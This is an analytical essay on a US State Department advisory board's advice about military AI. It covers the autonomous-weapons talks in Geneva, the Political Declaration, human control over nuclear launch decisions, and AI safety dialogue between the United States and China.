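The most original technical idea in the nuclear study was to design new American weapons and facilities from the start to allow for verification. Inspectors have to confirm how many warheads a missile carries without learning how the warheads work, which is difficult if the designers didn't plan for inspection. Board members asked officials whether anyone was working on this, but could not find anybody clearly responsible. Planning for inspection costs little compared with rebuilding a missile later, and weapons now in development will probably outlast several rounds of diplomacy.

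The board urged Russia to return to compliance with New START, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The two largest nuclear arsenals currently have no binding limits for inspectors to verify.

### Geoengineering and Chinese biotechnology

A 2024 board study explored whether the methods used to track nuclear proliferation could also track geoengineering, especially attempts to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight (Center for Climate & Security, 2024). One country could try this alone and affect everyone else's weather. The comparison with nuclear weapons is useful but limited, because a layer of particles large enough to cool the planet would be much harder to hide than a centrifuge hall. Monitoring would therefore matter most for preparations and small trials.

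The board met on 30 October 2024 and approved three more reports, which the department released on 20 November. The State Department's *Secretary’s International Security Advisory Board Releases Three Reports* (2024) gives their titles and subjects but no findings. One dealt with multilateral disarmament bodies, where many states negotiate limits on weapons. Another, *The Limits of Influence*, examined security cooperation as a way of gaining influence abroad, and its title suggests that the board had doubts.

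The third report, on biotechnology in China's military-civil fusion strategy (the pooling of civilian and military technology), was the closest in subject to the AI report. Kania and VornDick (2019), in *China's Military Biotech Frontier*, found that the strategy gives priority to biology, which Chinese military writers expected to transform warfare. According to CSET's *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, civilian organisations across China support the military, but Chinese leaders themselves say that integration is far from complete.

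Military-civil fusion complicates arms control because the Biological Weapons Convention permits research for peaceful and protective purposes and has no inspectors. A laboratory studying a dangerous virus may be making a vaccine or a weapon. Outsiders often look for military funding or staff to tell which, but those clues lose their value if ordinary laboratories also have military ties. The early-detection software that the board proposed in the AI report would have the same problem.

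Within months, the State Department's annual arms control compliance report described China's military as using AI in biological and toxin research with possible military uses, according to the Washington Times (2025). This fits the board's earlier warning that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop, though such research does not prove that a weapons programme exists.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, went further and saw "every reason to believe" that the Chinese Communist Party would weaponise biotechnology, according to Axios' *U.S. trails China in race to utilize biotech on the battlefield* (2025). It asked the US to spend at least $15 billion over five years. By contrast, Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argued in a 2025 article, which the Center for Global Security Research (2026) summarises, that advances in biotechnology do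 not automatically lead states to start biological weapons programmes.

Cross and Carus have the better argument on biological weapons, because a government also has to want them, and an army that releases a contagious disease may infect its own side. The commission's claim is easier to defend if "weaponise" covers any military use, such as new materials or better treatment for wounded soldiers. In June 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026) reported that China was acting on national strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data, areas in which the commission had urged the United States to act. Those steps could strengthen China's armed forces, but they would look much the same whether or not China had a secret biological weapons programme.

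## What became of the board's advice on military AI diplomacy?

The board mostly advised the State Department to continue what the Biden administration was already doing, so whether its advice was followed depended on the next president wanting the same things. By December 2026, the United States was resisting even mild international rules on autonomous weapons and had stayed out of the latest joint statement on military AI. The board's position on nuclear weapons has lasted better, and China has accepted part of it.

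### "Human judgment" or "human control"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has done most of the work. It decides by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

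In 2023, the United States and six allies put forward the Joint Proposal, a set of draft articles that apply the existing laws of war to autonomous weapons. For example, the articles would ban weapons designed to attack civilians, which are already illegal. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted a new treaty that would ban autonomous weapons operating without meaningful human control and regulate the others. Many governments also wanted a treaty. The board sided with the American approach and its wording.

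That wording comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, which the Biden administration revised in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

The argument against the term "human control" is that it suggests a person can steer or stop a weapon until it hits, which many guided weapons don't allow. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, a soldier locks the missile onto a tank and fires. The missile then follows the tank's heat image by itself while the soldier takes cover. If a civilian car pulls up beside the tank a few seconds later, the soldier can't call the missile back. Armies have used the Javelin since the 1990s without anyone seriously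 arguing that this makes it illegal, but a treaty that required human control up to impact could put its legality in doubt.

The term "judgment" avoids the problem because the soldier exercised it before firing. The US government has also pointed out that control can exist without much judgment. For example, an operator who approves every target a computer suggests after only a glance controls the weapon but exercises little judgment.

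Supporters of "human control" reply that they never meant a person must supervise a weapon until impact. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepts either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and treats the substance as more important than the term. Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), treats a user's practical understanding of how a system works as a key part of control. A soldier has control in this sense if they know how a Javelin behaves, choose the tank and check what is around it.

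A definition can also exempt existing missiles. At the last expert session of 2026, the chair said the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to distinguish between people choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and people giving the weapon a category and letting it find its own targets, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. On that reading, the Javelin would presumably fall outside the description, while a drone sent to destroy any tank it finds in an area would fall inside.

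The objection to "human control" therefore holds against the phrase alone, but not against a carefully drafted rule. The negotiators had largely settled the matter by using both terms. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the group's working draft that December, refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Turkey, which opposes a binding treaty, said at the last session that it could accept both words on the understanding that they did not require constant direct control.

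### The Geneva talks in 2026

The harder dispute was over whether to have binding rules. The experts had until the end of 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", a mandate that left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the same year.

Support for negotiations grew quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes the September 2025 session at which 42 states made a joint statement. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). They included 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW.

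The text got weaker over the same period. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft banned the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgment. By January 2026, Human Rights Watch was complaining that the draft called for such control but did not clearly ban weapons that lacked it.

The United States and Russia opposed a binding instrument and argued that existing law was enough, according to a March Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that diplomats were unsure on the last day of the September session whether the experts would agree on anything.

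They agreed, but only after a closed meeting in which the United States and Russia cut much of the text. The Washington Post reconstructed the meeting from documents and accounts from three people with knowledge of it. According to 谭's summary of the Post's report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), the deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably and required their users to consider ethics. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) leads with another deletion, the requirement that people review targets selected by AI. The two governments each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

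This went well beyond the board's advice. The board had supported a particular way of describing the human role, and human review of targets fits "judgment" at least as well as "control". The Pentagon's directive contained provisions similar to some that American diplomats removed. The administration may have been willing to follow such rules at home but not to include them in a text that might become law. It may also have been planning to loosen the domestic rules. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed only an update.

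In November, the CCW's members met to decide what would follow the expert group. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. The protocol first became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, both the phrase and the word were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States agreed to "elaborate" a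 possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules.

In his headline, Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but in his account Russia did most of the blocking that night. The United States benefited from the result and had helped weaken the text in September, though it is hard to say whether it would have stopped a treaty on its own.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, as other governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would be faster because no opponent would have a veto. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties, and they would probably stay out of a ban on autonomous weapons too. The Joint Proposal was supposed to avoid this problem with provisions modest enough for the major military powers to accept. The United States no longer supports even some of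 the milder provisions, so it is unclear what such an agreement would now contain.

### The Political Declaration

The board also supported the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States drafted in 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to check that their military AI complies with international law, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to train people to understand a system's limits. They also promise to test systems for clearly defined uses and to build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

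The declaration isn't binding, and nobody checks whether governments keep these promises, but a government can adopt it without waiting for Russia. It also covers all military uses of AI, including software that only recommends targets or plans supplies, whereas the Geneva talks deal with weapons. It could improve practice even without enforcement, because most armed forces have their own reasons to want systems that work.

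About 30 countries had endorsed the declaration when the final version came out in November 2023, and 58 had a year later. That is good for a voluntary text, but China and Russia were not among them. The board's support probably did not cause the growth, since American diplomats were already recruiting countries before the AI report came out.

The Trump administration has not publicly withdrawn from the declaration, but there is little sign that it is still seeking new endorsements. Its attitude was clearer at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States had backed the joint statements at the first two summits, in The Hague and Seoul. In Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a new statement of principles, but the United States and China did not.

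Refusing to sign the summit statement does not cancel the Political Declaration, which is a separate document. But a government that won't sign a new non-binding statement is unlikely to put much effort into promoting an older one from a previous president.

### Nuclear decisions

On nuclear weapons, the board was willing to let AI gather and combine information, but it wanted a person to decide whether to use the weapons.

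There are good reasons to use AI to sort warning and intelligence data. Satellites, radars and intercepted messages produce more data than duty officers can read, and an American president might have only a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. Faster sorting could leave more of that time for thinking. Deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons is different because the decision can't be reversed, a model has no past war between nuclear-armed states to learn from, and a machine can't be held accountable for a mistake.

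The weakness in this distinction is that whoever prepares the information can shape the decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that combining data with AI "may create false confidence" in what leaders are told. His warning, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, applies to the task the board was willing to give to AI.

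To confirm a missile attack, the United States uses both satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. As a hypothetical example, suppose each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. But if one AI system interprets both sets of data, and a flaw makes it misread both together, joint false alarms could happen as often as one day in 1,000. The screen would still show two sensors in agreement.

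In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because ground radars had not confirmed it and partly because a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles. He could make this judgment because he could see which system had raised the alarm and which had not. A single combined estimate, such as a 90 percent chance of attack, might have hidden that difference.

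The board's advice is therefore sound only if people can still see the separate pieces of evidence behind the combined picture. Some uses raise fewer difficulties. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) sees opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, where a mistake might lead to an unnecessary inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which draws on a February 2026 roundtable, also finds useful roles for AI, but finds that policy could do much to reduce the risks in nuclear command systems.

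Keeping a person in charge also does not protect the software from attack. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that an enemy could corrupt the data a model learns from. It adds that the Pentagon plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems. A cyberattack meant to disrupt a conventional battle could then look like an attempt to disable the nuclear forces.

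On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time China had made such a statement with the United States. The statement matches the board's advice, but there is no evidence that the board influenced it. The Pentagon had already promised to keep a person "in the loop" in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a year before the board approved its report.

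The United States accepted the word "control" here, which is consistent with its objection in Geneva, because a president can fully control a decision without being able to control a missile in flight. But the statement covers only the decision, so either country could keep its promise while relying on AI for everything its leader sees beforehand. The other country could not easily check this, because it would need access to secret command systems to learn what the software does.

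### Safety research with China

The board was open to joint research with China on AI safety, provided the work made Chinese systems safer without making them militarily stronger.

Safety and military effectiveness are hard to separate because reliability improves both. Suppose American and Chinese researchers found a way to stop image-recognition software from mistaking buses for armoured vehicles. A Chinese drone using it would be less likely to kill a bus full of civilians, but it would also waste fewer missiles. Research on making software harder to fool is worse for the United States, since its forces might be relying on decoys to fool Chinese drones.

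Even a pure safety device can fail the test. Permissive action links are locks that stop anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon, and they don't make the explosion any bigger. When China asked for help with them in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought the help would reveal too much about American warhead design. The locks can also have military value, since a government that trusts them can spread its weapons more widely.

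Some joint work passes the board's test. The two countries could agree on common terms for AI accidents, or compare general methods for testing software without sharing the software or the results. These confidence-building measures give away very little. But the test is too strict as a rule for everything else. If China's warning systems gave fewer false alarms, its nuclear forces would be more capable, but Americans would also be safer. It would be better to ask whether the lower risk of accidental war is worth the military gain for China.

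The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel easily meets the board's test. For instance, if an American company's AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Washington could say so before Beijing mistook it for a government attack. But the channel is only useful if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

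Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that China's official account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

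Bessent's version would be a much bigger commitment than the Lima statement because it would cover every military decision made with AI, not just the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also seem inconsistent with what American diplomats did in Geneva two months earlier, when they helped remove human review of targets. Without a text, neither government has to explain what "involved" means, so it is safer to treat the Lima statement as the two countries' firmest agreement on military AI.

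### How independent was the advice?

Michael Horowitz, the board member from the Pentagon, belonged to the group that wrote the AI report. The report praises the Pentagon's policy in this field, and his Pentagon office led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, so he was helping to assess his own work.

There was good reason to include Horowitz, who had studied autonomous weapons as an academic before he joined the Pentagon and knew what the directive required in practice. The other seven members of the group and then the full board also had to accept the text. There is no evidence that he wrote the favourable passages or pressed anyone to include them. But the board could have asked him only to advise on the facts and let others judge the policy.

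A bigger problem was that Bonnie Jenkins, who had requested the study and appointed the members, publicly presented the Political Declaration in February 2023, while the group was still working. The board was therefore reviewing a project that its sponsor was promoting. Its members may well have supported the declaration on its merits, as dozens of governments did, but their support adds little to the case for it.
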